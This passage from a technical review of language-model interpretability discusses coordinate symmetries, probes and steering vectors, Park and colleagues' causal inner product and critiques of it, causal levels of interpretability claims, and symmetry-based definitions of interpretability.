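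Projection also depends on which directions are perpendicular. This causes no problem in a pre-norm stream, but it does in head space. Projecting the line through (0, 1) out of the activation (1, 0) changes nothing. After the shear, the activation is still (1, 0) but the line runs through (1, 1), and perpendicular projection gives (0.5, −0.5). The two networks were equivalent before the intervention, but projection changes the activation in only one of them.

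### Moving a direction to another reading point

Copying a direction from one layer to another is sound in an ordinary pre-norm transformer, because all layers share one rotation. Yao and colleagues criticise the habit of doing this just because both layers have d dimensions. Equal dimensions are indeed not enough to make two reading points comparable, but this caution applies mainly to moves between the residual stream and the inside of a layer.

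The weights supply the correct map for such moves. In a head that computes keys as k = W_K x, displacing the normalised stream vector x by u shifts the key by W_K u. A probe maps back from the keys to the stream: if w reads a property from the keys before any position rotation, W_Kᵀw reads the same value from x, because w·(W_K x) = (W_Kᵀw)·x. Changing the head's coordinates changes w and W_K but not W_Kᵀw.

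To compare probes from different heads, whose key coordinates are unrelated, we map each probe back to the residual stream, with the normaliser's gain folded into W_K, and take the cosine there. The result doesn't depend on the choice of head coordinates, though Garg and colleagues' warning still applies.

### Choosing an inner product from the vocabulary

Where the architecture doesn't determine angles, a researcher can add an assumption that selects an inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) does this for the last layer, where the score of token y after text x is the dot product of a context vector λ(x) and an unembedding vector γ(y). For any invertible matrix A and constant vector β, replacing γ by Aγ + β and λ by A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the output probabilities unchanged, because the matrices cancel in the dot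 product and β adds the same number to every token's score.

The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it gives no reason to expect ordinary cosines between unembedding vectors to reflect meaning. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the same argument about embeddings in general, and reports experiments in which changes that preserve a model's function can substantially alter cosines and nearest neighbours. Which words count as most similar to a given word can therefore depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its vectors.

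In a model that ends with RMSNorm, such as LLaMA-2, the angle between two differences of unembedding vectors is well defined once we fold the final gain into the unembedding matrix. But this angle doesn't necessarily reflect relations between concepts, as Park and colleagues want an inner product to do.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable because every combination is possible, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not separable, since a word cannot be changed into both languages at once. A causal inner product is an inner product under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

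To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept says little about its value on a separable concept. Knowing that a word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This connects the inner product to the covariance of the unembedding vectors, Cov(γ), and leads to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

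where u and v are differences of unembedding vectors. The assumption does not determine a unique answer. A family of inner products with d free numbers satisfies their equations, and Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 without a principle that favours this choice. The formula does pass the symmetry test, because the covariance changes along with the vectors and A cancels.

It also turns probes into steering vectors. An unembedding direction u reads a concept from the context vector, so it behaves like a probe, and Cov(γ)⁻¹u is the matching steering vector. Suppose the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and two concepts have the directions (2, 1) and (2, −1).

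| | Raw direction (2, 1) | Cov(γ)⁻¹ times it, (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the reading of (2, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| Effect on the reading of (2, −1) | 3 | 0 |

The ordinary cosine between the two concept directions is 0.6, and steering with the raw direction changes both concepts. Under the new inner product, the directions are perpendicular, and steering with the converted vector changes only the intended concept.

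Park and colleagues tested the formula on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, gender, capitalisation and pairs of languages. For each concept they collected word pairs that differ only in that respect and averaged the differences of their unembedding vectors. Individual pairs aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than random pairs did, for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, except within groups such as the verb forms and the languages.

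The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish passages in Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. In steering tests, adding the converted gender vector after "Long live the" eventually made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five. In a related test, adding the vector hardly changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

These experiments concern the last layer, and Park and colleagues leave intermediate activations to future work. The method also needs pairs of words that differ only in the concept of interest. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) nevertheless uses the method to study the directions of languages, and *The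 Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to place context and token vectors in one space.

### Whitening can produce right angles by itself

Taking the inner product with Cov(γ)⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then using ordinary dot products. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, including meaningless concepts.

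They first imagine a model with as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening could then make all the token vectors perpendicular and equal in length. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, and an invented category, "blegg", contains a, b and c. If the category's vector is a + b + c, its dot product with a − b is 1 − 1 = 0, so the category is perpendicular to the difference between two of its members. This is one of the relations that researchers had offered as evidence of a meaningful hierarchy, but here it holds for any grouping of the tokens.

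Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make every pair exactly perpendicular. But two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. We should therefore expect nearly perpendicular directions even without any learned structure.

Golechha and colleagues mainly tested the follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025). It extends the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal", and checks its predictions on more than 900 concepts from the WordNet dictionary. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on categories of random objects and on emotion words, and found similar right angles, even with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. "Joy" and "sadness" were also nearly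 perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

This last result is harder to interpret than the control with random unembeddings. In the original framework, sadness and joy could be the two ends of one concept, whose direction is the difference between them, so there would be no second direction to form an angle with. The random control is the stronger objection because it shows that the geometry can arise without training.

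The objection weakens some evidence from LLaMA-2 more than the rest. The nearly perpendicular concepts are weak evidence until they are compared with random ones. Even the groups of related concepts may partly reflect shared words. If all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the differences "walks − walk" and "walking − walk" would have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract the vector for "walk".

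The steering result for "King" and "king" is not independent evidence either. Adding α times the converted gender vector changes their log odds by exactly α times the causal inner product of the gender direction and the difference between the two tokens. If that inner product is near zero by default, the odds will hardly change.

Separate word pairs for gender line up with one another, and a direction built from vocabulary items separates French from Spanish passages. Perpendicular token vectors would not produce the first result, and whitening does not explain the second. Both findings support linear directions for the concepts, but they don't show that Cov(γ)⁻¹ is the right way to measure angles between them.

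A more direct way to test whether two concepts are independent is to change one and measure the other. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Steering with a concept's feature changed that concept as intended, but also significantly affected probes for other concepts. An inner product can be used to predict which concepts a displacement won't affect, but measurements like these can show that the prediction is wrong.

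### When the trained weights are the subject

One objection to the scheme is that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model. Yao and colleagues agree, and ask for evidence from other training runs only when a claim is more general. Some reading points have more of this evidence than others. Murphy and Brostow's transfers between language models show that angles among output-related directions in the stream agree fairly well across separately trained models. To support a general claim about keys, a researcher could match heads across training runs by what they compute, then check whether the cosines between the keys of the same tokens also recur.

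Monitoring a single model doesn't require such evidence. But if an engineer rotates or rescales the weights, for example to compress them, they must adjust the monitor to match.

Another objection is that the four-part scheme only renames assumptions that careful researchers already state. Park and colleagues, for instance, had stated their choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues reply that stating the choice makes a vague disagreement precise. The Park and Golechha groups can now argue about whether a particular inner product supports a particular claim that two directions are perpendicular.

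That is a real but limited benefit. The covariance formula fully satisfies the symmetry conditions, but this does not weaken Golechha and colleagues' objection. To settle the dispute, we need comparisons with random categories and untrained weights, which the scheme does not require.

### Decoding, control and causal claims

A method can also fail for reasons unrelated to coordinates. In the two-unit network whose readout weight for x₂ is zero, the claim that a probe can read x₂ is invariant, but it would be wrong to infer from this that the network uses x₂.

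Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose to prevent such errors by stating claims in the language of causal inference. A researcher should name the quantity that would answer the question (the estimand), the interventions needed to measure it, and the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They sort questions into three levels:

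- An association asks whether activations predict a property. A probe can answer this.
- An intervention asks whether changing the activations changes the output on average. Steering and ablation can answer this for the inputs tested.
- A counterfactual asks what the model would have done on one particular input if an activation had been different.

An accurate probe does not show that its direction controls the output, because an earlier layer might influence the activation and the output by separate routes. Successful steering does not show that the model normally uses that direction, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

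The set of explanations that remain after testing is usually larger than an orbit under the symmetry group. Joshi and colleagues compare this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, a new intervention can distinguish between two explanations that both fit earlier tests. For tests that use only inputs and outputs, the symmetry group sets the minimum ambiguity, and the design of the experiment determines how much more remains.

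### Defining interpretability by symmetry

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) consider existing definitions of interpretability too informal to test, and in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* they propose a definition based on symmetries. These symmetries concern the relation between a model and its user, and do not involve changes to the weights.

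| Proposed symmetry | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can translate an input into familiar terms, predict the answer, and reach the model's own answer in translation |
| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything relevant to the task |
| Concept-closure invariance | Translation between the model's terms and the user's preserves which objects each term covers |
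| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about |

The last requirement makes interpretability depend on the user. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only about weighted sums cannot reproduce this model, but a researcher who also understands functions with a bend can. By this standard, a sparse autoencoder does not make a model interpretable if an arbitrary network still connects its features to the output.

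Barbiero and colleagues discuss the objection that symmetries may not be enough, since researchers disagree about what properties such as simplicity mean and may later discover others that matter. They reply that the framework can grow, because a new property can follow from an existing symmetry or lead to an additional one. This flexibility also makes the claim that four symmetries suffice difficult to refute. They call for a systematic check that existing criteria follow from the four.

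*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper with several of the same authors, uses a different list of symmetries. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) derive three from premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think. They say that other premises would lead to other symmetries, and report that language models built to satisfy these three perform as well as comparable opaque ones.

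Yao and colleagues use symmetry to ask a different question, whether a person can predict a model's answers. Rotating the model's residual stream does not affect this, so inference equivariance does not limit claims about stream coordinates. The claim "these activations span 37 dimensions" stays true when the activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix, but it may not help a user predict what the model will do.
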